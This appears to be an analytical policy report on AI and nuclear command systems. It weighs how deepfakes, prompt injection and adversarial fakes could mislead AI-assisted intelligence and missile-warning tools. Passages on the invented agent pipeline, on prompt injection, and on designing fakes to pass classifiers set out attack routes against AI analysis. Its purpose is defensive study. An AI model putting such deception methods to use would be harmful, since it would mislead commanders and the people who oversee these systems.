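| Stage | What the agent does | What happens to the fake |
|---|---|---|
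| Planning | Splits the question into parts and passes them to other agents, one of which looks for orders from the leadership | The video now answers a question that the software is asking |
| Gathering | Searches databases and the open internet, choosing sources as it goes | The agent retrieves the video, along with three news sites that have reported on it |
| Converting | Turns the speech into text and shortens it | The odd lip movements that might have alerted a viewer disappear, leaving a plain sentence |
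| Ranking | Scores each item for relevance and for support from other sources | One video looks like four sources, while a satellite image showing nothing unusual scores low and drops out |
| Following up | Searches for more on the top items | A blurred picture of lorries near a garrison now looks like a deployment |
| Drafting | Writes the assessment | "The minister ordered units to deploy" becomes "missile units are deploying" |
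| Saving | Stores its conclusions for the next shift | The next night's work starts from the conclusion, without the video |

The fake gains the most credibility at the ranking and drafting stages. During ranking, repetition is treated as confirmation. During drafting, an inference is written as an observation, so a reader has no reason to ask about the video behind it. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem in an imagined naval task group. Their agent carries both its own inferences and sensor detections from one watch to the next without labeling them, so the relieving officer cannot tell them apart.

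Both examples are invented, and they illustrate how an error could grow, not how often it would. Better-designed software could stop the fake at several points: it could trace the news sites back to the single video, keep a link to the original and label every inference. But the false assessment reached the commander without anyone breaking into a system, and each stage worked roughly as its designers intended.

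### Supplying content instead of breaking in

An agent that searches the internet will collect an adversary's material during normal work. Passwords and access controls do not help, because the material is public and the agent has permission to read it. Automatic checks on incoming data are also of limited use. Richard and colleagues point out that a check on format, type or permitted range does not show that the content is safe for a language model to process.

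However, militaries have long deceived enemies by planting false information for them to collect. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used double agents, dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade German commanders that the main attack would come at Calais. German intelligence gathered much of this material itself, so the Allies did not need to enter a German headquarters to plant it.

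Prompt injection fits less easily into that history. A German analyst might have believed a forged dispatch, but no sentence in it could have made him silently discard the rest of the day's reports. A command hidden in a retrieved document can make a language model do this. Defenders of the continuity view can reply that databases long confused data with commands in a similar way, and that engineers learned to send the two separately. That remedy is harder to apply to a language model, since it has to interpret text to summarise it. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such attacks succeed.

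### Faults that engineers cannot simply patch

After the false alarms of June 1980, investigators blamed a particular chip, and NORAD changed the format of a particular message. A trained model has no equivalent part to replace, and training it to handle one deceptive input better may change how it handles others. Mishra and Reiner list resistance to deliberate manipulation and "truly trustworthy reasoning" among the technical problems that may take longer to solve for military use.

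Agents are also harder to test, and Williams's argument has detailed support on this point. Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and concluded that agents weaken all eight assumptions they identified behind the practices. For example, testers normally specify a system's inputs in advance, but an agent picks some of its inputs while running. Testers also rely on repeated trials being comparable, but a small difference early in an agent's work can alter every later step. And they treat a test result as valid until someone changes the software. An agent that stores memories can start behaving differently without a version change, so nothing would prompt a new test.

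Richard and colleagues inferred these problems from how agents and test methods work and did not test any agents. They also relied on public documents, and classified programmes may have dealt with some of the gaps. They do not conclude that testing is useless. A tester may still support a narrower claim, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission or that separate software blocks certain actions.

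Militaries cannot patch human gullibility or carelessness either, so they limit what any one person can do, and they can put similar limits on a model. In 1979, nobody could reproduce the exact failure that had sent simulated missiles to NORAD's displays, but moving software tests to a separate site dealt with the danger. Engineers can therefore contain a fault they do not fully understand, which weakens the claim that learned faults leave defenders helpless. However, an agent that must read outside material is harder to contain than a test computer.

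Better models may not remove this vulnerability. Calabria (2026) forecasts in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* that more capable AI may make fewer routine errors but mislead more convincingly when it is wrong, which could make leaders overconfident in a crisis. This is a problem for anyone relying on experience, because staff who have seen an agent get things right for a year have less reason to check it when someone plants a fake.

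### One model behind many assessments

Dual phenomenology works because satellites and radars are prone to different errors. Analysts who rely on the same AI model may make the same error, and a commander could take their agreement as confirmation.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five analysts has a 30 percent chance of recognising a fake. If they judge it independently, the fake gets past all five about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵). If they all accept the verdict of one model that also has a 30 percent chance of recognising it, the fake gets past them 70 percent of the time, because one check has replaced five.

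The Pentagon is encouraging wide use of generative AI. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, reports that 1.5 million people use its platform, GenAI.mil. That figure does not show how many depend on the same model or whether any of their work reaches a nuclear commander. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, recommends that militaries avoid a single shared vulnerability in the AI that controls their autonomous forces. The advice applies equally to AI used for analysis.

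Human institutions can also have a single point of failure. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence passed it to American intelligence, and it helped shape the official US estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 and appeared in Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. Many experienced people read reports that depended on his account, so the assumption of five independent analysts is generous to human staffs.

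Deceiving AI agents still differs from deceiving human analysts in two ways. First, linked agents could repeat a false item in dozens of documents overnight, whereas Curveball's story took years to travel from his first interviews to Powell's speech, and some officials raised doubts along the way. Second, an adversary may be able to rent or download a model similar to its rival's and test deceptions on it in private, which it cannot do with the rival's analysts. Using several different models would reduce both dangers, though models trained on much of the same text may share some weaknesses.

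### Influence that users do not know about

Shanahan's warning about adjacent systems depends on a path from those systems to nuclear decisions, and US policy is to build one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The strategy has three pillars, "sense", "make sense" and "act", and AI is central to the second. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate NC3. Connecting the networks makes it easier for unlabelled AI output to reach a nuclear commander, though it does not mean that this will happen.

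Even a single tool can hide the origin of a judgement. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) warns that analysts and policymakers who use combined data often see only the output, without knowing which data went into it or whether someone had manipulated that data to mislead the system. A tool can also hide uncertainty. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that AI may be good at detecting a launch but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat, and that its assessment could still influence the decision.

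Leaders have rarely seen the raw evidence. A president's intelligence briefing already condenses the work of many people whom the president will never meet, and their choices are as invisible as an AI agent's. But a commander can usually telephone the author of a report and ask for the reasoning behind its conclusion. If an AI agent wrote the draft and an officer approved it in a hurry, the officer may be unable to answer.

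Wehsener and colleagues also ran a tabletop exercise that seems to count against the worry about hidden influence. Their project brought together senior US officials and AI researchers, and players in the exercise trusted human sources of advice more than machine ones. People who distrust a tool are unlikely to accept its fabrications easily. However, the exercise took place in early 2023 or before, and the researchers left the size of the gap in trust for further study. They also thought AI might eventually overcome the distrust, since automated systems already play a large part in intelligence and surveillance. The players also knew which advice came from a machine. Shanahan worries about reports that no longer include that information, so he wants staff to disclose their use of generative AI.

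### Choosing what to read and what to leave out

All intelligence staffs discard most of what they collect, and they sometimes make mistakes when they do. An agent may be easier to check afterwards than a human analyst, because engineers can make it record every search and every document it rejected, while few analysts could reconstruct a night's reading in that detail.

Richard and colleagues focus on who selects the sources of information. In their naval example, the agent decides where the picture of the surrounding sea is incomplete and which ships or aircraft to query, so it judges the completeness of its own work. They argue that choosing the sources gives an agent a share in command decisions, because commanders reason from the information it supplies. A military can give an agent that share without anyone deciding to.

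Omissions are also hard for a reader to notice. The commander could question the sentence about missile units deploying, but would not know to ask about a satellite image the agent had left out. The record of searches would help only if someone had time to read it, and on Blair's timeline the president has about seven minutes. In a slower crisis the staff might have hours, and a second team could search the same material without the agent. A human staff already has some of this protection, because its members read different things and may object when a colleague leaves something out.

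### How the weaknesses combine

Shanahan grants that some effects of AI "might not differ substantively from the pre-AI era". He also calls humans "highly fallible", so he is not comparing AI with a perfect staff. He argues that several ordinary weaknesses could combine with catastrophic results, and that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. This limitation makes his warning hard to refute, but it also means that nobody can say how likely such a failure is.

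Linking more tools together does not always make deception easier. In the invented assessment, the fake looked more credible after each stage because each stage worked from the output of the one before. If every stage had checked the original video against independent evidence, the same number of steps would have given the staff more chances to catch the fake. Part of the vulnerability therefore depends on how militaries connect their agents, which they can still change. Prompt injection is harder to prevent this way, because the attacker's instruction may be in the original document itself.

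## The view that deepfakes outside nuclear systems are the larger danger

The fake video of the defence minister can do harm without passing through any AI tool. The commander or the president might see it on a phone before an analyst has looked at it. Some specialists consider this danger at least comparable to tampering with military software, because an adversary who can deceive leaders, their staffs or the public directly doesn't need to interfere with NC3 or the intelligence tools around it.

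### From a video to a misread warning

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes how this could happen in the United States. The president may legally order a nuclear strike, whether first or in retaliation, without consulting anyone. When sensors detect a possible attack, officials look for other evidence, some of it unclassified. They may check foreign leaders' recent statements and search social media and foreign news for accounts from the scene. Military officers, civil servants and political appointees then choose what to pass upward and how to present it.

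A deepfake could mislead the people doing this checking or reach the president without going through them. Dumbacher notes that President Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them, as do many of his close advisers. A leader who has just watched a convincing fake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an assault on an American ally. In both examples, the sensors correctly detect real activity, but the leader misinterprets it.

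Dumbacher's essay calls deepfakes in open media "nearly as dangerous" as an AI system that hallucinates an attack while interpreting early-warning data. The main argument for ranking them higher is that tampering with warning data takes skill and access to the system, whereas anyone can post a video and a president's phone is not air-gapped. Herbert Lin, whose description of machine learning as ordinary programming supports the continuity view, shares this concern. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, Lin argues that language models take so little expertise to use that many more actors can now spread disinformation.

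Dumbacher suggests that Congress could require future presidents to consult its leaders before a nuclear first strike, or to wait while intelligence professionals validate the information behind it. Dumbacher argues that accuracy should come before speed because American forces could retaliate even after absorbing an attack.

### Catalytic nuclear war

The deception could also come from a third party. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which they called catalytic nuclear war. It never happened, and many experts came to regard the idea as unworkable. Johnson (2021) argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that digital technology has made it more plausible and has put it within reach of groups that could never build or buy a nuclear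 weapon.

Johnson sketches three fictional scenarios in a piece for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. In one, a non-state group launches a cyber operation against two nuclear rivals and makes each believe that the other is responsible. In another, someone floods social media with false satellite images of a state's mobile missile launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first because it cannot tell whether the images are genuine. In the scenario closest to the opening example, one state hires hackers to fake a video of a second state's commanders plotting a first strike on a third state, and the hackers leak it into the third state's AI-assisted intelligence system.

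For any of these to end in nuclear war, several things have to go wrong together:

1. A third party wants the two states to fight and expects to escape the consequences.
2. The two states are already in a crisis, so each is inclined to believe the worst of the other.
3. The fake reaches people who decide or advise, and it fits what they already fear.
4. Neither state traces the fake to its maker in time.
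5. At least one government concludes that waiting is more dangerous than striking first.
6. Messages between the two governments fail to correct the mistake.

Johnson accepts that the sequence could stop if software exposed the fake or the accused state reassured its rival through a back channel. The decision to strike first is the hardest part to explain. A government that suspects missile launchers are moving can often look for them with its own satellites, and even if it finds them, it can raise its alert level, disperse its forces or demand an explanation. Johnson's scenarios go straight from doubt to a pre-emptive attack. That is easier to imagine for a state with few satellites and a small arsenal that it fears losing. Johnson expects the pressure to be greatest on states with weaker command systems or fears for their survival, and gives North Korea, Pakistan and India as examples.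 A severe crisis would also make several of the six conditions more likely at once, so the number of conditions does not by itself make the outcome remote.

Johnson's best real example is a false written news story from 2016 that involved no AI. AWD News, an obscure website, reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter with a veiled nuclear threat, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The tweet was not an order to the armed forces, and there is no public evidence that Pakistan changed its alert level.

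### What real fakes have done

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a video on the website of a Ukrainian television channel in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It spread widely on social media. Zelensky answered the same day with a genuine video, and Ukrainian forces kept fighting. The fake was crude, and the Ukrainian government had warned of such a video two weeks earlier. In *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023) expected the problem to grow, since nearly any party to a war could now produce realistic video of its opponent's leaders.

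A deepfake of Vladimir Putin followed on 5 June 2023, when hackers broke into radio and television stations in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border and played a speech in which he appeared to announce martial law there and a general mobilisation. Some people believed it, according to Dumbacher. Within hours, the Kremlin described it as a hack, and no mobilisation followed. Neither incident is known to have changed any official decision.

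The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are a more relevant test, because both countries have nuclear weapons. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait* describes each side watching the other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths". In one altered video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. The video drew hundreds of thousands of views, and several Indian news outlets reported it before fact-checkers exposed it. Fake satellite images also circulated, according to a later AFP report in NDTV's *AI-Generated Fake Satellite Images Fuel Misinformation In US-Iran War*. Again, there is no known case of a fake changing what either government did.

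The volume was far greater in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. BBC Verify, in a report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, found that false videos and satellite images had received hundreds of millions of views.

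One of the best-documented fakes came from the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper linked to the Iranian state. It posted "before" and "after" satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) reports that this post alone had over 950,000 views. The first image was a real Google Earth picture of an American naval base in Bahrain, taken a year earlier, and the second was an AI-altered copy. Journalists had established this by 9 March, nine days after the war began. Iran had in fact attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. A government that trusted the fake might therefore have reached a roughly correct conclusion, and would have had less reason to question the next image from the same source.

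Commercial satellite companies made checking harder. Planet Labs extended its delay on images of the region from four days to two weeks to prevent their use in targeting. The delay mattered much more to journalists and countries without their own satellites than to the US government.

Some public figures fell for fakes. Texas governor Greg Abbott reposted a video game clip as real combat footage and deleted it after other users pointed out the error, according to TechBriefly's *BBC Verify U.S.-Iran conflict sees record-breaking deepfake content* (2026). The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that a British member of parliament had shared a fake image of a funeral for Iranian schoolchildren. Neither politician has any part in nuclear decisions, and the published fact-checks report no change in any government's policy.

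In the summer of 2025, an impostor used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress over Signal. The Cipher Brief's *Deepfakes and the War on Trust* recounts that a few of them replied before security staff established that Rubio had not sent the messages. No policy decision is known to have resulted. But a fake sent privately to one adviser could go undetected for longer than one posted to millions, because far fewer people would be examining it for mistakes.

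These cases count against the idea that a good deepfake easily influences a government. They are weaker evidence about a nuclear crisis, because officials rarely disclose what misled them and most of these fakes were propaganda for a mass audience. Even their effect on that audience is uncertain. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion.

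### How detectors work and where they fail

Most deepfake detectors are classifiers trained on genuine and fake examples. Different detectors might look for lip movements that do not match the sound, traces an image generator leaves in a picture's fine texture, or gestures unusual for the speaker. Some AI companies also put an invisible watermark in everything their tools produce. AFP found Google's watermark, SynthID, in a fake satellite image that purported to show Israeli and American jets striking an aircraft silhouette painted on the ground in Iran. Watermarks help only when the faker has used a tool that adds them, and a state with its own model would not use such a tool. Provenance records instead mark genuine material.

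Deepfake detectors are trained on the fakes available at the time. Newer generators leave different traces, so a detector may be trained to find flaws that no longer occur. Social media platforms also compress and resize videos, which removes some of the evidence and adds distortions that can look like signs of AI.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested existing detectors on real and fake material that people had come across online during 2024. Open-source detectors' scores were 50 percent lower for video, 48 percent lower for audio and 45 percent lower for images than on older test sets. On the scale used, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so a detector that lost half of a near-perfect score would do about as well as guessing. Commercial detectors did better than open-source ones but did not match human forensic analysts.

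The Iran war produced a small example of the same weakness. An image of burning Qatari oil fields had the Google Gemini logo in the corner, but the detector DW ran on it gave only a 73 percent confidence that it was AI-generated. DW's fact-checkers cautioned that such tools also flag genuine pictures.

When fakes are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose an intelligence staff must screen 1,000 videos, ten of them fake, with a detector that is right 90 percent of the time on both fake and genuine videos. The detector will flag nine of the fakes and 99 of the genuine videos. Eleven of every twelve alarms will be false, one fake will get through, and the staff will have 108 videos to check by other means. A detector can narrow the search, but a commander would be unwise to treat its result as proof.

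Human investigators often expose fakes by comparing them with other evidence. In the Tehran Times image, the parked cars were in exactly the same positions as in the year-old original. Another fake had meaningless coordinates printed on it. Intelligence services can make better comparisons than journalists because they have their own satellites and intercepts. Those sources are less useful against a fabricated recording of a private meeting, because there may be no original and no other recording to compare it with.

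### Genuine messages that people reject

The spread of fakes also gives people a reason to reject real material. Five days into the Iran war, social media users were already wrongly flagging genuine images as false, according to the European Broadcasting Union's *AI on the frontlines*.

The clearest case concerned Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons. Rumours of his death were already circulating when he gave a video briefing on 12 March 2026. Viewers pointed to a frame in which he seemed to have six fingers and concluded that the video was AI-generated. Fact-checkers showed that the extra finger was an illusion, but the chatbot Grok told users the opposite. On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands, and the next day he posted another from outdoors. Many viewers dismissed both as fake. On 17 March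 he appeared with the American ambassador and said he was alive.

Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, cites monitoring data showing that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times across six platforms between 9 and 17 March. One post had 8.3 million views. A detection company found no sign of AI in the café video, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results from the videos they examined. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, reports that three further teams judged the café video very likely authentic and attributed oddities that some tools had flagged to ordinary features of the recording, such as the contrast between a cup and a jacket.

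In 2022, Zelensky dealt with a deepfake by posting one genuine video. In 2026, several genuine videos of Netanyahu failed to convince many people that he was alive. The doubters were mostly members of the public, however. Other leaders could telephone his office, and no government is known to have acted on the belief that he was dead.

Once people know that realistic fakes exist, dishonest people can dismiss true evidence as synthetic, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In a nuclear crisis, a government could dismiss an authentic recording of its own preparations as fake. And if an honest government tried to calm a rival by releasing footage of its missile units back in their garrisons, the rival might think the footage was another deception.

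Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned about the wider effects of AI fakes at a conference in Honolulu in August 2026. He said that his own staff had made them as pranks and that an outsider "probably couldn't tell the difference". He was mainly concerned that doubt about what is true would make it harder for the United States to unite people to deter or resist an attack. In Defense One's report, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, a military counter-intelligence official said that every source of information would become "increasingly suspect". Bradley was talking about military operations and deterrence in general, and his evidence was anecdotal, so his warning is better evidence of what commanders fear than of how nuclear decisions would go wrong.

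### Authentication and earlier beliefs

The main objection to this view is that nuclear forces do not act on broadcast video. Missile crews fire only on an authenticated order, and a deepfake of the president would not contain the code needed to give one. Missile warnings come from sensors, and governments have official lines of communication in a crisis. When India and Pakistan stopped fighting on 10 May 2025, their directors of military operations arranged it by telephone, despite the fakes circulating online. Wilde (2025), in *Pyrite or Panic?*, also favours institutions over digital tools as protection against deepfakes.

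Official communication lines are useful only if both sides use them. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, so Dumbacher overstates the gap in writing that Washington has a hotline with Moscow but none with Beijing. But Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

A deeper problem is that authentication confirms who is speaking but not whether what they say is true. A president with the correct codes can still be badly misinformed, and officials can lie through genuine channels. In October 2022 Russia's defence minister telephoned several NATO counterparts and told them that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026) summarises the analyst Polina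 Sinovets's argument that Moscow backed this claim with deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible nuclear strike of its own. Nobody doubted that the calls were genuine, but the United States, Britain and France rejected the claim, and international inspectors later found nothing to support it.

Beliefs formed before a warning arrives also affect how people read it. In an invented example, a certain pattern of sensor data is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than on a day without one. If officers start out thinking the chance of an attack is one in 100,000, the data should raise their estimate to about 1 percent, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If a week of fabricated videos has already raised their starting estimate to one in 1,000, the same data should raise it to about 50 percent, even though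 the sensors are equally good in both cases and nobody has tampered with them.

Something like the reverse happened during the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, disbelieved the satellite warning, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen. An officer who had spent the week seeing convincing evidence of American preparations might have been less sceptical.

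This reply applies only if a false or ambiguous warning arrives while people still believe the fake. An adversary cannot easily arrange that, although it could time a video to coincide with a known exercise or missile test. Shanahan points out that some crises give leaders days or weeks to deliberate, which is long enough to expose many fakes.

Deepfakes can more easily influence decisions short of a launch, because those decisions do not require a missile warning. If the commander in the opening example believes the video, bombers may disperse and submarines may leave port. The other side's satellites will detect those movements, and its leaders will then be responding to real military activity. Exposing the video as fake may not persuade either government to stand down at that point.

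## The view that AI makes nuclear systems harder to deceive

AI might also help a commander's staff catch a fake video, or a warning team dismiss a false missile track before anyone alerts the president. Several current and former officials think careful use of AI would make leaders less likely to act on false information than they are today. They want to use AI in warning, intelligence and network defence, and to keep the decision to launch with people.

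### The case for using more AI

General Cotton and Admiral Correll are the most senior supporters of wider AI use. Both endorsed AI in their statements to Congress as STRATCOM's commanders. In testimony that Hays quotes, Cotton also promised that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Hays notes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of NC3.

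In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire says he thinks AI has to be "throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly improve early warning and detection. McGuire worked for the National Security Commission on AI and then at the White House, where in mid-2021 he suggested that the United States promise not to let AI decide on nuclear use. In the interview, he objects when people turn that promise into "no AI in NC3".

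McGuire says people can use AI to detect deepfakes. He cites Grok, the chatbot on X, which he says quickly identifies many clearly false posts. But Grok also told users that a genuine video of Netanyahu was fake, so it is a poor example for a nuclear command to follow. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official who took part in the same interview, is closer to the continuity view. He calls planted deepfakes "a different flavor of an existing problem" and thinks specialists may worry about them too much, given how slowly AI is entering nuclear decision support.

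In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former senior State Department official, argues more generally that an AI tool should be compared with the process a president would face today, which allows a few minutes and a limited menu of prepared options. The tool could improve on that process even if it were worse than a large staff with days to think. Ford is writing about choosing a response, but the same comparison applies to warning. Operators already sift thousands of ambiguous detections, and a tool only has to help them do it better.

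Peters (2026), of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that AI should estimate how an adversary would react to American strikes. In his invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons, and the model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases and a 12 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii. Peters supports wider use of AI, but his proposal does not support the claim that AI makes deception harder, because such a model would not detect deception. It would depend on intelligence about China's leaders and forces, which China could try to falsify, and there is no record of similar wars to check its percentages against. Ford doubts that software can manage escalation at all.

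### Telling missiles from noise

According to Hays, American satellites in the 1970s already used the infrared signature of a missile's exhaust to distinguish the missile from background clutter. Agahi suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the signatures of earlier ones and combine the result with other sensor data and intelligence. No test results for such a system are public.

Software for rejecting false missile tracks is much better documented. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an official Space Force article, reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A Space Force team won an internal competition and received $3 million to reduce false alarms with machine learning, and Northrop Grumman developed the software.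 The software examines dozens of features of each track, including speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false as the data arrives.

In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the method cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's web page *Ground Systems* gives the reduction as 70 percent. At the Space Force's figure of 80 percent, operators would have far fewer false tracks to review, but they would still see about 1,300 a month, or 240 for each real one.

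The claim about real events is harder to assess because the Space Force did not publish how many real events the study contained. If the mix matched everyday operations, 100,000 tracks would include about 83 real launches. Zero misses in 83 launches is statistically compatible with a true miss rate as high as 3.5 percent, or one launch in 28. The result would be stronger if the engineers included extra real launches, as they may well have done.

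Descriptions of the software also differ on what happens to a rejected track. Sodders writes that the software will reduce the number of false events operators see. A Northrop manager, John Stengel, told the trade publication C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the software would label a doubtful track and still show it to the operator. Hiding the track saves operators more work, but showing it lets them overrule the software. The Space Force planned to accept the system for operational use in early 2025, but there is no public notice that it did. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still treats the system's success as uncertain.

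Another system is already in service. On 23 September 2025, a warning squadron in Colorado accepted new software for processing infrared satellite data, part of a programme called FORGE. Its developer, SciTec (2025), says the software uses "AI/ML throughout the stack" and can detect stealthier threats sooner. This is the clearest public sign that machine learning has reached operational missile warning, although SciTec does not say which functions depend on it. In their announcements, Space Systems Command, which ran the programme, and Space Operations Command, whose squadron uses the software, promise better accuracy but do not mention AI or give test figures.

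SciTec mainly claims greater sensitivity, which is different from resistance to false data. Stengel points out that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. One AI system may therefore create some of the noise that another has to remove.

### Fakes designed to pass the filter

Northrop developed its method from archived satellite data, in which the false tracks overwhelmingly came from natural phenomena or equipment faults. An adversary trying to simulate an attack would give a false track the speed, shape and altitude of a real missile. A classifier working as designed could then label it as real.

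The filter could even make such a fake more convincing. Today about one track in 1,200 is real, so operators have good reason to doubt any single one. If the filter removed 80 percent of tracks, about one in 240 would be real, and operators would be right to take each remaining track five times as seriously. They would give the same added trust to a fake that passed the filter. The fake would still have to deceive the ground radars before the warning counted as confirmed.

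The opposite mistake, missing a real missile, is also possible because a new type may not resemble anything in the archive. Stengel says engineers will add new weapons to the training data as other countries change their arsenals, but they can only do this once someone has observed the weapon or predicted how it will behave. An adversary might also use an adversarial example to disguise a real missile.

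### Finding faulty sensors

Agahi proposes using AI to find unusual patterns in sensor readings that could reveal broken equipment or unreliable data. She argues this would be especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

The American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 are weak support for this proposal because the sensors were working both times. A tool that monitored only the sensors would have detected no fault. To catch the errors, it would have had to compare the sensor data with the commanders' displays, and NORAD added a check of that kind after June 1980 using ordinary software. The Soviet alarm of 1983 is a better case for AI because it is usually attributed to a satellite registering sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

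Deliberate tampering is harder to detect than a fault. An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like, so an attacker can try to supply normal readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz. A detector monitoring the same data as the operators there would have found little wrong, although one connected to separate vibration sensors might have detected the damage.

### Watching networks and people

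AI can also look for intruders by learning the usual pattern of activity on a network and flagging departures from it, such as a maintenance account copying files it has never used before. Hays suggests that AI could detect jamming, false signals or a cyberattack on nuclear communications and reroute messages faster than people could. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has been developing autonomous agents to defend critical networks, but Hays presents their use in NC3 only as a possibility. Space Systems Command says that FORGE's engineers built in cyber defences from the start, but does not say whether those defences use AI.

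A defensive tool of this kind must monitor most of the network and may be allowed to block or redirect traffic, so an intruder who took it over could do both. The SolarWinds attackers exploited a similar position of trust. An attacker might also trick the tool into blocking a genuine message by making it look suspicious. Designers can reduce that danger by requiring a person to approve any change to a warning link, but the tool would then lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

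Attackers are gaining from AI too. In September 2025, five months after Reiner judged that defenders were benefiting more, the AI company Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 targets. The campaign was probably sponsored by the Chinese state, and AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own software before an enemy does, but they benefit only once they have installed the repairs. That may be slow on a warning computer, where engineers must test every change before they trust it. Intelligence tools connected to the internet are easier to update but also easier for attackers to reach. It is therefore unclear which side will gain more, and the answer may differ between the core of NC3 and adjacent systems.

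None of these tools would stop an insider with legitimate access. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin proposes using AI to help decide who may work with nuclear weapons and their command systems. The Pentagon already evaluates these people continuously for problems such as debt, drug misuse and security violations. AI could search the large volume of incoming records and flag concerns for a person to review. It could also help confirm people's identity on entry, for instance by recognising how they walk.

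Lin offers both as suggestions for nuclear work. The US government has used AI to help monitor security-clearance holders more generally, who numbered 1.1 million according to a 2019 news report that Lin cites. Screening might identify an employee whom a foreign service could bribe or blackmail, but it would not identify an honest contractor who unknowingly carried malicious code into a secure site.

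Lin considers an AI application less risky when mistakes do little harm, people have time to review the output, and they can check it against a known truth. Personnel screening mostly meets the first two conditions. For false-track rejection, investigators can usually establish later whether a missile was launched, but a mistake could do great harm and operators have only minutes to find it. Lin regards judgements about intent as especially unsuitable for AI, which counts against the sort of model Peters wants.

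### Evidence that would show a net gain

A convincing test would give the same mixture of real events, accidental faults and deliberate fakes to experienced teams with and without the AI tool. The mixture would include weapons missing from the tool's training data. A red team playing the attacker would design the fakes knowing how the tool worked, and would also attack the tool itself. The testers would record how often each team believed a fake, how often it dismissed a real event and how long it took. They should also try a cheaper alternative, such as an extra analyst or a direct line to another sensor, because simple measures like these solved much of the problem in 1980.

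No public test comes close to this. The false-track study is the best available, but its published results cover recorded tracks and include no comparison of human teams and no opponent trying to defeat the software. NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* rates AI for nuclear communications and decision support as "relatively low risk" and probably stabilising. That rating is an expert judgement. The paper's summary calls for more technical research and does not give early warning the same rating.

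The Pentagon may have unpublished results from stricter tests. Some of its newer contracts could make such testing easier. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit requires bidders for its missile-threat tool to document their algorithms, models, and training and test data so that the government can evaluate them. Hays recommends red-team exercises and continuous checks for any AI in NC3.

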